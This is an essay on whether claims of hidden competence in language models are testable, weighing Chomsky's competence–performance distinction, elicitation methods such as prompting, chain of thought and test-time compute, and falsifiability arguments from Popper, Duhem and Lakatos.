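# Is hidden competence in language models a testable claim or an excuse for failure?

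## Competence, performance and how language models are tested

Hidden competence is an ability that researchers attribute to a language model even though the model fails a test of it. A language model is a program trained on large amounts of text to predict what comes next. Such models often get an answer wrong, then get it right when someone changes the wording or allows a longer reply. Some researchers conclude that the model had the ability all along and that something interfered with it. Critics reply that a defender can always find some obstacle to blame, so no failure would count against the claim. The dispute is about whether claims of hidden competence are falsifiable, meaning that some possible observation would contradict them.

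In *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, Millière and Rathkopf (2026) used one sentence from WinoGrande, a test of common-sense reasoning in which the model fills in a blank. Someone trying to make lamps by putting glow sticks in mason jars has to buy larger jars because the ___ were too big, and the options are "jars" and "glow sticks". The model, an experimental one that Jonas Geiping and colleagues built in 2025, refines its internal state over a number of steps set by the tester before it produces a word. After a few steps, the model gave "jars" the higher probability, but with more steps it gave "glow sticks" the higher probability.

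The first result could mean that the model cannot work out what was too big, or that it can but the tester stopped it too early. Millière and Rathkopf take the second reading because the model later succeeded. But this is one sentence with two possible answers, and a model with no grasp of lamps would pick the right noun half the time. Someone who prefers the first reading can also say that the system can do the task with dozens of steps but not with a few, and that nothing was hidden.

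Whether a model fails a test because it lacks an ability or because the test didn't bring the ability out has practical consequences. Developers test models for dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computer systems, and a failed test is reassuring only if the model lacks the ability. If a poor prompt caused the failure, a user with a better prompt may succeed where the tester did not. The distinction also affects blame when a model writes faulty code. The model may be unable to do better, but if it is able, the fault needs another explanation, and some definitions of misalignment apply only in that case.

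### From speakers to models

The terms "competence" and "performance" come from linguistics. In 1965 Noam Chomsky distinguished competence, a speaker's knowledge of a language, from performance, the speaker's actual use of it. He held that linguistic theory describes an ideal speaker with no memory limits or lapses of attention. Real speech is full of false starts and slips, so it is only indirect evidence of a speaker's knowledge.

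In an example from *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020), English speakers easily understand "The dog who bit the cat barked" but may get lost in "the dog who bit the cat that Jay's son Ross fed barked". They know how relative clauses work, but the second sentence overloads their working memory and attention. Pencil and paper help with that, but not with a sentence of Mandarin, which an English speaker who doesn't know the language lacks the knowledge to understand.

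Psychologists who study infants and animals test for hidden competence by removing a suspected obstacle to performance. Babies drop their toys as if they didn't know the toys would fall, but poor control of their hands could explain that. Experimenters therefore measured how long infants looked at things instead, and infants stared longer at an object that floated without support. With chimpanzees the suspected obstacle was the vocal tract, so researchers raised a chimpanzee, Nim Chimpsky, among people who taught him American Sign Language. He learned some words and short phrases but never acquired the syntax. Firestone thinks this makes it safer to conclude that chimpanzees lack the competence for language. The experiment was a test because either result was possible, although someone who still believed in the hidden competence could have named a second obstacle afterwards.

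People disagree about whether a computer program can know anything, so Millière and Rathkopf define performance and competence without using the word "knowledge". They define performance as how closely a system's behaviour matches some standard of success on a task, and competence as the system's computational capacity to meet that standard under fair testing conditions. Conditions are fair when performance factors, which are causes of failure outside the competence being tested, do not hinder the mechanisms behind that competence. The definition also excludes success by luck, for instance on a test whose right answers happen to be very common words.

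The definition now depends mostly on the word "fair". A researcher who says that a time limit made a test unfair has already decided that speed is not part of the competence. The definition leaves that decision to whoever uses it, so two researchers can accept it and still disagree about what a given failure shows. Millière (2024), in *Language Models as Models of Language*, also doubted that Chomsky's distinction applies to models unchanged. Many human failures have temporary causes that an experimenter can control, and a poor method of reading out a model's answer is not quite the same. He saw a closer parallel to these human failures inside the model, where one learned process can compete with another.

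### Passing without competence

Performance can overstate or understate competence. A student might pass a test by cheating, without having the ability it measures, or have the ability and fail because of panic. Millière and Rathkopf complain that people who study language models draw only one kind of inference, from bad performance to missing competence. That seems overstated, since Jiang and Zhai (2026), in *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, object to the opposite habit of inferring an ability from a good benchmark score.

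In their test, a model is given a list of comparisons such as "Amy is in front of Bob" and has to determine whether the person at one end of the line is in front of the person at the other. Each problem comes in two versions with the same answer. The second version shuffles the list and restates some comparisons in reverse ("Bob is behind Amy"). *R* is the share of problems on which the model gets both versions right, *D* is the share on which it gets both wrong, and *U* is the share on which it gets exactly one right. The three shares add up to 1, and mean accuracy is *R* + *U*/2. With 1,024 names in the line, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 had a mean accuracy of 73.1%, but *R* was only 56.8% and *U* was 32.7%. About 16 points of its accuracy came from problems it got right in only one version.

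Even a pair of right answers doesn't show that a model worked through the chain. The person at the very front appears in only one comparison, so, as Jiang and Zhai concede, the model can answer by finding that line.

Their standard is nevertheless strict. They credit a model with the competence only if it answers correctly at every problem size and in every equivalent wording, so they count failures from overload against it, even though Chomsky's ideal speaker is exempt from such limits. A person who had to keep 1,024 names in their head would also fail. Their test can show that a model fails to meet the standard, as they acknowledge, but it cannot identify the cause.

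### What a tester can vary

Given a stretch of text, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. A separate procedure picks a token and adds it to the text, and the model runs again. Researchers use the term "elicitation" for changing the prompt, sampling, tools or training to get a model to show an ability.

Small changes to the prompt, the text that the model receives, can matter a great deal. When Jiang and Zhai replaced "front" and "behind" with "left" and "right" in otherwise identical problems, GPT-4.1's accuracy fell from 93.1% to 70.9%. The accuracy of Qwen3.5-27B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, rose from 81.4% to 86.2%, which reversed the two models' ranking. GPT-4.1 leaned towards "yes", giving that answer to 78% of the left–right prompts although half the correct answers were "no".

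A prompt can also contain worked examples. A test without any is "zero-shot", and one with a handful is "few-shot". Van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026) point out in *Agentic Large Language Models* that human subjects often get instructions and practice trials. A model tested zero-shot may then face a harder task than the people it is compared with.

Researchers can test a language model without asking it anything, by comparing the probabilities it assigns to two sentences. A sentence's probability is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it. The sentences are usually a minimal pair, meaning they differ in one feature and only one is acceptable, as with "Rachelle had bought that chair" and "Rachelle had bought that chairs". *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models* (Hu and Frank, 2024) compares this method with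 prompting. In the first method, the model passes if it gives the acceptable sentence the higher probability. In the second, the prompt shows both sentences, asks which is more grammatically correct, and requests the answer 1 or 2. The researchers then compare the probabilities of "1" and "2", once for each order of the sentences.

The second method requires the model to interpret a question and connect a numeral with a sentence, skills that are separate from grammar. Across tests of grammar, word prediction and two kinds of reasoning, Hu and Frank found that models scored lower with this more demanding method, and the gap was widest for models with fewer parameters and less training data. They used only one wording for each question, so that wording may explain part of the gap, though Hu and Levy had earlier found a similar pattern using three wordings.

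Hu and Frank compared free answers with a forced choice on reasoning problems. For example, a chair and a coat cost $13 together, the chair costs $10 more than the coat, and the model must find the price of the coat. In the free version, the model writes an answer. In the forced choice, the researchers compare the probabilities the model assigns to the right answer, $1.50, and a tempting wrong one, $3, averaging over tokens because the answers can differ in length. The model passes if the right answer is more probable, even if it would have written some other number in the free version. Passing is reasonable evidence of a preference between the two answers, but rather weak evidence that the model can solve the problem. Forced choice doesn't always improve results, since West and colleagues found that models did better when they answered freely. Hu and Frank suggest that deliberately deceptive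 answer options in that study may be the reason.

A language model assigns probabilities to possible next tokens, and a sampling procedure chooses one. The procedure can always take the most probable token, or it can draw at random in proportion to the probabilities, with a temperature setting that makes unlikely tokens more or less likely. A single draw may give a wrong answer to a question the model usually gets right, or a right answer to one it almost always gets wrong. Some testers therefore draw many answers and report pass@k, the probability that at least one of *k* sampled answers is correct. If each answer is correct with probability *p*, independently of the others, pass@k equals 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ. A model that is right 2% of the time then has a pass@100 of about 87%. But guessing the answer to a yes-or-no question by coin flip gives a pass@10 of 99.9%, so a pass@k score means little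 without knowing what guessing would score.

**Chain of thought and output limits.** A model that must answer at once has only one run of its network to find the first word of the answer. A chain of thought, which is text the model writes before its answer, gives it many more runs, and each written step becomes input for the next. Millière and Rathkopf compare this to allowing a student pen and paper. They cite theoretical work by Merrill and Sabharwal showing that transformers, the design behind almost all current language models, cannot solve many step-by-step problems in a single run.

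GPT-5.4 correctly answered 77.1% of the original versions of Jiang and Zhai's ordering problems with reasoning switched off. At high effort, it answered 99.9% correctly, using about 2,000 reasoning tokens per problem. In a separate set with 2,048 names, it scored 94.0% on the original version at high effort but 65.0% on the equivalent version. That set also presented the problems differently, so its size alone may not explain the drop.

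Testers usually also cap the number of tokens. A model that hits the cap before it reaches its answer scores zero, as does a model that answers wrongly, and testers have to look at the outputs to tell the two apart. Jiang and Zhai report that the cap cut off no outputs at high effort in the set with 2,048 names.

A language model may be able to use tools such as a calculator, a search engine or a program that runs code. Van Duijn and colleagues call the code that surrounds a model and manages such tools its harness, and they point out that the whole system may have an ability that the bare model lacks. In their example, the cooperative card game Hanabi, explicit steps for reasoning and verification turned failed coordination into reasonable play. The system certainly succeeded, but how much credit the model deserves depends on how much of the task the harness did.

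Unlike the methods discussed so far, fine-tuning changes the model's weights, the numbers that training sets, so the model that passes afterwards is not quite the one that failed. Jiang and Zhai tried two forms of fine-tuning. Supervised training, in which the model learns to reproduce given answers, did little for problems held out of the training set. Reinforcement learning, in which the model produces its own attempts and training strengthens the ones that score well, helped more on such problems but still left substantial failures.

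### Base, instruction-tuned and reasoning models

Developers train models in stages, and a test that suits one stage can be a poor test of another. A base model has learned only to predict text. Given an exam question, it may continue with a second question, because exam papers list one question after another. A false-belief test asks where a character will look for something that was moved in his absence. Van Duijn and colleagues note that a base model may be unable to answer such a test in the required format but may still show the relevant competence in the probabilities it gives to different endings of the story.

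Instruction-tuned models are trained further on requests paired with suitable responses, and often then on human judgements of their answers. Researchers can question these models directly, but their probabilities are harder to interpret. Van Duijn and colleagues report that training on human feedback made GPT-4's answer probabilities a worse guide to how often its answers were right.

Reasoning models, early examples of which were OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1, go through an additional training stage. According to Millière and Rathkopf, this stage typically combines supervised training on selected chains of thought with reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. The tester can then limit how many tokens the model uses for thinking, and they call it premature to infer that a model lacks competence because it failed under a low limit. Whether a newer model works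 as a reasoning model depends partly on its settings. Jiang and Zhai ran GPT-5.4 at four levels of effort, from none to high, and Qwen3.5 with its thinking mode off. On the original versions of these ordering problems, GPT-5.4 got more than a fifth wrong at the lowest setting, but not at the other three.

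## The case that models know more than they show

Firestone argued in 2020 that a difference in behaviour between a machine and a person can have a shallow cause, and he proposed three rules for finding out whether it does. He was writing about programs that classify images, in answer to people who inferred from a bizarre error that the machine's processing was nothing like a person's. One person may enjoy a maths puzzle that frustrates another, and two people may see the same dress in different colours, without any radical difference between their brains. Psychologists did not conclude from babies dropping toys that babies know nothing about gravity, and Firestone wants researchers to give machines the same benefit of the doubt.

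### Three rules for a fair comparison

The first rule is to give machines the same limits that humans have. Adversarial images are pictures altered to make a network give them a completely different label, sometimes so slightly that people see no change. People may miss the change because human eyes blur fine detail before it reaches the brain, and some alterations are too small to show up on an ordinary screen. Some researchers nevertheless took the networks' errors as a sign of an astonishing difference in how people and machines process information. Elsayed and colleagues put a model of the retina in front of several image networks and looked for alterations that would still fool them. To make these networks call a cat a dog, they had to add features that also looked doglike to people, and people who saw the picture briefly called it a dog too.

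Firestone's next rule is to give humans the same limits as machines. An image network can answer only from a fixed list of labels, which may include "crossword puzzle" and "school bus" but nothing like "grey bars on a swirling background". Zhou and Firestone showed people patterns that looked meaningless but networks had confidently labelled, and made them choose between the network's label and others from its list. They chose the network's label more often than chance. A network that answers "crossword puzzle" may only be giving the nearest label it has.

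The last rule is to fit the task to the species. Psychologists who study rewards give rats water and children stickers, because rewarding both with dollars would make a poor comparison. Ullman and colleagues tested people and networks on small patches cut from photographs. As patches showing an aeroplane shrank, people's accuracy at recognising it collapsed at a certain size, while the networks' accuracy declined gradually. Ullman and colleagues inferred that people, unlike networks, rely on discrete features. However, they had chosen the patches by testing people. When Funke and colleagues chose patches by testing networks, the networks' accuracy collapsed just as sharply.

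Only the patch experiment comes close to revealing a hidden competence. People made the machine's mistake with the artificial retina, and the machine's answer looked less strange with the fixed labels, but a machine didn't do something it had seemed unable to do in either case.

Firestone also cites networks that classified a picture of a cat with elephant skin as an elephant. Geirhos and colleagues trained networks on images in which texture gave no clue to the category, and these networks classified by shape. Firestone thinks the original networks could have used shape but had never needed to. That seems too generous, because the new training produced different weights. The experiment shows that a network of this design can learn to use shape, but not that the original networks already could.

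### Where Firestone accepts that the competence is missing

Critics could fairly call these rules excuses if they only ever worked in the machine's favour, but Firestone gives two cases in which the failure remained after researchers had removed the suspected obstacle. One is Nim, the chimpanzee who never acquired the syntax of sign language and whose vocabulary stayed far smaller than that of children with similar experience.

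The other case concerns convolutional networks, a common design for image recognition. Kim, Ricci and Serre trained nine of them on simple line drawings. The networks easily learned to tell whether two shapes touched, or whether one enclosed the other. When they had to tell whether two shapes were the same or different, all nine stayed at or near chance. People need six examples to learn one such problem, but the best network was not significantly above chance after a million.

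Firestone checks this result against each of his rules. Giving the networks human limits would not help, since people already do better even without the networks' advantages. People and networks choose between the same two labels. The drawings do not seem to favour human vision either, and ducklings, pigeons and insects can all do similar tasks. He concludes that the difference is probably deep. He allows that some other test might still reveal the ability, just as Nim might one day learn language under more accommodating conditions, but he doesn't credit the networks with the ability on that basis.

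Critics say that defenders of hidden competence can always name one more obstacle. Firestone could have done so here but didn't. He follows rules about which obstacles to look for, and once he has ruled those out, he accepts the failure as evidence that the model lacks the ability, so his claims can be shown to be wrong. A more stubborn researcher could keep naming obstacles without breaking the rules, but would be departing from Firestone's practice.

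Later work partly overturned his verdict on the networks. *Convolutional Neural Networks Can (Meta-)Learn the Same-Different Relation* (Gupta, Rane and colleagues, 2025) retested the designs Kim and colleagues had used, with two, four or six convolutional layers, on ten versions of the task, each with a different kind of shape. After ordinary training the networks averaged about 50%, no better than guessing, though the smallest network did well on two versions.

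The researchers then switched to meta-learning, which looks for starting weights that let a network learn each version of a task with very little practice. In each practice round, the network saw four to ten labelled pictures of one kind of shape and then judged three more. Both methods used the same pictures. With meta-learning, the six-layer network was almost perfect on the ten versions. The researchers also held one kind of shape out of training at a time and tested the network on it. The network scored about 95% on all but three of these unfamiliar kinds and beat chance on all of them.

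Kim and colleagues wrote of a "fundamental inability" in networks of this type, a claim that is now hard to believe. But the networks they trained did answer at chance, and Gupta and colleagues trained new networks rather than getting better answers from those. Firestone's verdict holds for particular trained networks but not for the design. Claims about language models can be ambiguous in the same way. "It can't do this" may mean that the model can't do it as it stands or that no further training would enable it to, and success after retraining refutes only the second claim.

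### What can get in a language model's way

Millière and Rathkopf extend this approach to language models. They use the term "auxiliary oversight" for the habit of overlooking causes of failure other than a missing competence. An animal that ignores a mark on its face in the mirror may recognise itself and not care about the mark. A bilingual child may miss a word in one language because the word from the other interferes. For language models, Millière and Rathkopf distinguish extra task demands, limits on computation while the model is answering, and interference between its internal processes.

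**Extra task demands.** A test makes an extra demand when it requires a second skill besides the one it is meant to measure, as when a prompt asks which of two sentences is more grammatical. Millière and Rathkopf call such a demand auxiliary if it makes performance worse and is conceptually independent of the competence in question. By this definition, a longer question that leaves scores unchanged doesn't excuse failure, and neither does the need to carry digits in a long addition, because carrying is part of adding.

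A tester can measure whether a task demand lowers scores, but whether the demand is independent of the competence being tested depends on how one defines that competence. A defender can always narrow the definition after a failure. In the dispute over letter-string analogies, for instance, the two sides disagree about whether a test of analogy may require counting.

Millière and Rathkopf also give a criterion that depends less on definitions. They ask whether a failure comes from the parts of the system that produce its successes or from other parts. Evidence about the model's mechanisms can answer this. But a tester must first know which parts produce the successes, and for most abilities of large models nobody does.

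Sometimes the form of the input suggests why a model fails. *Deflating Deflationism* (Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues, 2025) discusses the well-known difficulty models have had counting the letter "r" in "strawberry". A model receives text as tokens, and the word may arrive as "str", "aw" and "berry", so the model has no direct access to the separate letters. The paper compares this to a problem of perception and treats the failure as weak evidence about the model's reasoning. This explanation is testable, because it predicts that the same model should count better when each letter arrives as its own token. If the model still miscounts, tokenization was not the only cause.

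**Limits on computation.** Here the model has too few resources for the task itself, even without a second task to handle. Millière and Rathkopf's clearest example is the sentence about glow sticks in jars, which the model completed correctly only after enough internal steps. *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning* (Geiping, McLeish and colleagues, 2025) describes how that model works. Most language models pass their input through a fixed stack of layers once for each new token, but this one can repeat some of its eight layers. The first two turn the text into an internal state, the middle four revise that state, and the last two turn the result into probabilities for the next token. The tester chooses how many times to run the middle four, which receive the current state and the original input each time. With 32 repetitions, the computation is as deep as that of a 132-layer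 network.

The question and the weights stay the same however often the layers repeat, so a better score cannot come from a clearer prompt or extra training. This makes the model a cleaner test of a computational limit than chain of thought, which also requires the model to put its intermediate steps into words.

Geiping and colleagues' results for whole benchmarks are more informative than that single sentence. On WinoGrande, where guessing scores 50%, the model got 49.4% with one step, 55.2% with four and 59.4% with 32. Even at its best, it was wrong on about two items in five. Earlier in training, extra steps had not helped on this benchmark, and the model scored 53.8% with one step and 52.9% with 32.

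A much stronger result comes from GSM8K, a set of school-level maths problems on which guessing scores nothing. The researchers gave the model worked examples and let it write out its reasoning. It solved none of the problems with one internal step, but with 32 steps it solved 34.8% under strict marking of the answer's format and 42.1% under looser marking.

Whether the one-step model was hiding anything is less clear. Geiping and colleagues found that the model's scores with one step hardly improved over the last three-quarters of training, while its scores with 32 steps kept rising. They infer that the later gains lie entirely in the repeated layers. After one step, then, the model has not done the computation that would produce the answer, so a better question could not bring it out.

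Millière and Rathkopf can reply that competence, as they define it, is a capacity to succeed under fair conditions, and that limiting the model to one step is unfair. The number of steps varied randomly during training, with an average of about 32, so a tester who allows only one takes away something the model was trained to use. The developers chose that average before anyone saw these test results, so what counts as fair here does not depend on which setting gives the higher score.

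Ordinary models may face a similar limit. *Encode, Think, Decode* describes a base model that was trained further to repeat a few of the layers that matter most for reasoning. Its accuracy on GSM8K rose by up to 28.4% in relative terms, which would take a model from 40% to about 51%, for example. But the extra training may also have improved the layers themselves, so the gain doesn't show how much the original model could have done with more steps.

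Interference occurs when a network learns a sound method for a task but also learns something else that overrides it. Millière and Rathkopf cite small networks trained on modular addition, in which memorised answers got in the way of a general method. A tester can remove an extra task demand by rewriting the test, and can lift a computational limit by allowing more steps. Interference, however, comes from the model's own weights, which makes it the most doubtful of the excuses Millière and Rathkopf offer.

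### Failure as the default verdict

Millière and Rathkopf think that researchers tend to read a model's failure as incompetence without checking for any of these causes. They suspect that researchers have a respectable wish to avoid seeing human qualities where there are none, but they point out that one bias does not cancel another. Buckner (2021), in *Black Boxes or Unflattering Mirrors?*, draws a similar lesson from the study of animals, where researchers worked hard to stop crediting animals with abilities they lacked and only recently began to worry about overlooking abilities that animals have. He uses the word "anthropofabulation" for scoring a machine against an inflated picture of human ability. For example, critics call neural networks inscrutable, and Buckner answers that human decisions are often opaque too.

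Millière suspects that critics may expect near-perfect grammar scores from a network while ignoring the slips that people make. He sees two ways to treat people and models consistently. If competing processes inside the model sometimes block what it has learned, researchers can discount some of its errors as they discount a tired speaker's. Or, if human performance reflects competence more closely than linguists usually assume, researchers can count both groups' errors and test them under matched conditions. The second policy is easier to check because no one has to decide in advance which errors are superficial.

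Grzankowski and colleagues propose that a failure justifies inferring that a model lacks an ability only if no equally good explanation is compatible with the model having it. This rule is sensible, but much depends on what makes an explanation equally good. If any conceivable obstacle qualifies, no failure can count as evidence against an ability. An obstacle shown to affect the model on other tasks deserves more weight than one invented to explain this failure. Grzankowski and colleagues accept that a sufficiently catastrophic pattern of errors would be strong evidence against an ability, but they do not say how bad it would have to be.

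Proponents also point to errors that people make despite knowing better. Asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, many people answer "two", although the Ark was Noah's. Early or smaller language models often did the same. A person who can then say who built the Ark evidently knew the story and missed the trick. A tester can ask a model the same question. A correct answer is evidence of the knowledge that does not depend on explaining away the original mistake. If the model cannot answer, the comparison with careless human readers no longer supports the claim that it knew.

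### When the model's method is not a human one

Besides auxiliary oversight, which is a mistake about failed tests, Millière and Rathkopf describe a related mistake about passed tests. They call it mechanistic chauvinism, the assumption that a model's solution cannot be general if it differs from the way people solve the problem, however well the model performs. They imagine a model that has learned a method of addition no person would use. If the method works for new numbers as well as for those in the training data, they see no reason to deny that the model can add.

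Millière and Rathkopf think some linguists are wrong to deny that language models have syntactic competence. These linguists argue that even a model that matches human judgements of grammar lacks the competence, because it predicts words statistically and does not apply the rules that linguists attribute to the human mind. Millière and Rathkopf answer that there is growing evidence of hierarchical syntax inside language models, even if the computations differ from those in linguistic theories.

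People are the only undisputed users of language, and models learn from text that people wrote, so human cognition is a natural place to start when judging models. Millière and Rathkopf agree, but they object to turning every feature of the human case into a requirement. If someone defines competence so that it needs a biological brain, for example, no experiment on a language model could bear on whether the model has it. Denying competence on that basis is unfalsifiable, which is the same fault critics find in claims of hidden competence.

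Once defenders of this argument give up the human method as the standard, they also have to say what makes another method good enough. Millière and Rathkopf's answer is that it must be robust and general, and failures on new problems are evidence about whether it is. A defender who says the model's unusual method is a real competence because it generalises cannot set aside every case where it fails to generalise.

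### Masked or merely fragile?

Millière and Rathkopf raise an objection to their own account of interference. If one part of a model keeps overriding another, the model's competence may be fragile rather than hidden. They reply that researchers can isolate the sound mechanism from the interfering one and show that it works, even if its output does not always reach the answer.

Philosophers have long had a similar dispute about dispositions, which are tendencies such as being poisonous or breakable. Arsenic is still poisonous when someone takes it with an antidote, because the antidote masks the disposition without removing it. The question is harder when the mask is part of the thing itself.

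In *Dispositions, Rules, and Finks*, Handfield and Bird reject the idea that someone who follows a rule imperfectly simply has a disposition to follow it that other dispositions mask. They object that some of the interfering dispositions are fairly permanent and internal to the person. A memorised answer in a model's weights is also permanent and internal. If the argument carries over to models, a model with such an answer does not straightforwardly have the competence that the answer blocks.

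In *Superficial Dispositionalism* (2010), Ashwell argues instead that masks can be internal. Suppose a poisonous berry has a skin that nobody can digest, so anyone can swallow it whole without harm. It seems wrong to say that peeling the berry makes it poisonous, because the poison was already there under the skin.

The berry comparison supports Millière and Rathkopf if a network has a part that, like the berry's skin, interferes with a sound mechanism. To show this, researchers would have to disable that part, leave the rest alone, and find that the model now succeeds on problems it has not seen. They would also have to show that disabling other parts of similar size does not help as much. Finding the sound mechanism would not be enough, since Millière and Rathkopf concede that researchers can decode a circuit (a group of connected parts that seems to carry out some operation) even when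 it contributes little to what the model does.

Even if an experiment of this kind succeeded, their definition would allow a model to have a competence that it never shows to anyone who uses it. Conditions are fair, on that definition, when nothing impedes the mechanisms behind the competence, so no test of the intact model is fair if the impediment is built in and always active. "Fragile" then seems too kind a word for what the whole model can do, although one of its parts may work well. "Masked" is a better description when the interference depends on the question and the intact model succeeds on other questions that need the same ability.

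A riddle that Grzankowski and colleagues discuss could be an example of this. A father dies in a car crash, his son needs an operation, and the surgeon says "that boy is my son". The traditional answer is that the surgeon is the boy's mother. Some models still gave that answer when the riddle was changed so that the mother died. Grzankowski and colleagues suggest that the models matched the question too quickly to a familiar answer. To test this, someone could keep the family relations but replace the crash, the hospital and the surgeon with an unfamiliar story. If a model then works out who the speaker is, the familiar riddle was probably interfering with an ability it has. If it makes the same mistake, interference from the familiar riddle can't explain that mistake.

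## The case that hidden competence can excuse any failure

Suppose a model gets the altered surgeon riddle wrong, then fails again when someone sets the same family relations in an unfamiliar story. A defender can give up the claim that the model has the ability, or can say that the new story was confusing for some other reason. If the defender says this after every failure, nobody can use the claim to predict what the model will do.

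### Why no list of failures contradicts the claim

Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, set out the definition of ability that they think people who build and test models use in practice. They call it the orthodox analysis. On this analysis, a model is able to do a task if and only if there is some set of background conditions in which it reliably does the task. Background conditions are whatever a tester can change while keeping the same model and the same problems, such as the wording of the prompt, the sampling procedure and even the program that divides text into tokens. With *M* for the model, *X* for the task and *B* for a set of conditions, the definition is:

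*M* can do *X* if and only if ∃*B* (*M* reliably does *X* in *B*)

The symbol ∃ means "there is at least one". Suppose a model keeps giving wrong sums when a tester asks "What is 23 + 34?" and similar questions. This shows that the model does not reliably add when asked in that way. But the definition requires reliable success under only one set of conditions, which may not be the set the tester used. To deny the ability, the tester would have to show that the model fails under every set of conditions, and even a thousand failed prompts would not show this, because the next one might succeed.

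In 1934 the philosopher Karl Popper concluded that a bare claim that something exists is not falsifiable and so does not belong to empirical science. For example, one sighting would prove that a white raven exists, but an unsuccessful search can't refute the claim, since the bird may be somewhere else. By contrast, the claim that all ravens are black can be refuted by one white raven, though no number of black ravens proves it. Popper did not think claims of existence were false or meaningless, and he allowed that they can help to make predictions as part of a larger theory.

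Most language models accept only a limited length of text, so the number of possible prompts is finite, but it is too large for anyone to try them all. A model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has about 10⁴⁷ possible prompts of just ten tokens.

The difficulty disappears when someone limits the search. If a defender says the model will succeed with at least one of 20 listed prompts, a tester can try all 20. Harding and Sharadin describe a realistic case in which a company's customers can choose only from a fixed menu of questions, which software then turns into prompts. Anyone who claims the model can do a task in that setting has in effect listed the prompts to test. The charge of unfalsifiability is therefore fair against a claim that leaves the conditions open, but not against every claim that a model can do better than it did.

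### Blaming the test instead of the model

Even with the prompts fixed, a defender can dispute what a failure means. The physicist Pierre Duhem argued in 1906 that an experiment never tests a hypothesis alone. Newton's theory that light consists of particles implied that light travels faster in water than in air, but Léon Foucault found in 1850 that it travels more slowly. Duhem held that this result showed that at least one of the assumptions behind the prediction was wrong, but not which one.

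A prediction about a language model also depends on several assumptions. If *C* is the claim that the model has the competence, and *A*₁ to *A*ₙ are the other assumptions, the prediction has the form:

if (*C* and *A*₁ and … and *A*ₙ), then the model answers correctly

The other assumptions might be that the prompt is clear, that the output limit is high enough, and that the marking program recognises a correct answer in an unusual format. A wrong answer shows that *C* or at least one of the other assumptions is false, but a defender can keep *C* by rejecting any of the others. A critic who rejects *C* trusts all the others, often without checking them.

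Duhem thought that scientists had to rely on good sense to decide what to blame. Imre Lakatos wanted a more definite standard, and in 1970 he illustrated the problem with an imaginary astronomer who never gives up Newton's laws. When a planet strays from the path those laws predict, the astronomer proposes that an unseen second planet is pulling on it. When telescopes find nothing, he says that a cloud of dust is hiding the second planet. When a satellite finds no cloud, he says that a magnetic field disturbed its instruments.

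Lakatos did not object to such repairs in general. Astronomers explained irregularities in the orbit of Uranus by proposing an unseen planet, and in 1846 they found Neptune close to its predicted position. They also looked for a planet near the Sun that would explain Mercury's orbit, but there wasn't one. In Lakatos's terms, a repair is theoretically progressive if it predicts something new, and empirically progressive if some of what it predicts turns out to be true. A series of repairs that only accommodates known results is degenerating.

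This standard separates good explanations of a model's failure from bad ones. Attributing miscounted letters in "strawberry" to tokenization meets it, because that explanation makes a new prediction that could be wrong. Saying "the question must have confused it" predicts nothing until someone specifies a question that would not. The standard can also show that a defence is going badly, but a defence that looks hopeless may later recover, and Lakatos gave no point at which to abandon it.

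### Older versions of the complaint

Psychologists have argued for decades about whether infants might fail some tasks despite having the ability being tested. Mitchell's essay *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, based on her talk at a 2025 machine-learning conference, describes the best-known example. Jean Piaget noticed that babies younger than about nine months do not look for a toy hidden under a cloth, and concluded that they do not understand that it still exists. Many later psychologists thought that babies do understand this, but forget the toy or cannot coordinate the movements needed to reach it.

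These psychologists relied partly on how long infants look at events that should be impossible. In 1998 Marshall Haith objected to this evidence, and to what he called rich interpretation more generally. An infant may look longer at an event because it is less familiar, or because a trace of what the infant just saw has not yet faded, without reasoning about hidden objects. Haith was criticizing generous readings of success rather than excuses for failure, but such readings also make a claim of hidden competence harder to test. On Popper's account, one success is enough to prove that something exists, which helps only if people agree on what counts as a success. If they excuse every failed search and also accept a doubtful measure of success, no result can count against the claim.

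In Mitchell's other example, researchers handled an excuse somewhat better. In 2007 Hamlin and colleagues reported that infants who had watched a puppet show preferred a puppet that pushed a climber up a hill to one that pushed it down. Scarf and colleagues noticed that the climber bounced at the top only after it had been helped. When they varied the bouncing, infants preferred the puppet from the scene in which the climber bounced. When it bounced in both scenes, they chose each puppet about equally often. Hamlin replied in 2015 that other differences in the new scenes might have stopped infants from seeing that the climber had a goal.

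In reply, Hamlin blamed the failure on a performance factor, but that explanation could be tested. If the original scenes were clear enough, infants shown them again should still prefer the helper. In 2024 researchers reported that they had repeated the original study across 37 laboratories and found no significant preference. Someone could blame the new study too, but their explanation would have to hold across all 37 laboratories.

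In linguistics, critics have made this complaint about Chomsky's distinction between competence and performance. Wang and Ma (2026), in *Large Language Models and Impossible Language Acquisition*, argue that all evidence about a speaker's competence comes from performance, so observation gives no basis for separating the two. They compare the distinction with one in logic that the philosopher W. V. Quine had dismissed as "a metaphysical article of faith". Their argument goes too far, because scientists often use observable effects to learn about things they cannot observe directly. The distinction is testable when a linguist also explains how performance works, as with the sentences that pencil and paper make easier to follow.

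Ramchand (2025) defends generative grammar, the tradition that Chomsky founded, but urges her colleagues to develop theories of how competence relates to performance so that their claims to explain language are more secure. Ambridge and Blything (2024), in *Large language models are better than theoretical linguists at theoretical linguistics*, make a related complaint about theories of verbs. English speakers say both "The ball rolled" and "Someone rolled the ball", but they say "The man laughed" and not "Someone laughed the man". According to Ambridge and Blything, linguists' verbal explanations of this pattern either make no precise numerical predictions or need extra assumptions to make them. If such a prediction fails, linguists can blame the extra assumptions, as Duhem described, although this complaint isn't about competence as such.

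### What sceptics about language models actually claim

Sceptics about language models have mostly made different objections. Roni Katzir and Danny Fox argue that these models are poor theories of human linguistic cognition, partly because the models do not separate competence from performance. Linguists attribute people's trouble with nested clauses to limited working memory, not to their grammar, but a language model has no such division between grammar and memory. Katzir (2026) still lists competence versus performance as one of two considerations about the architecture of language models, along with the difference between what is correct and what is likely.

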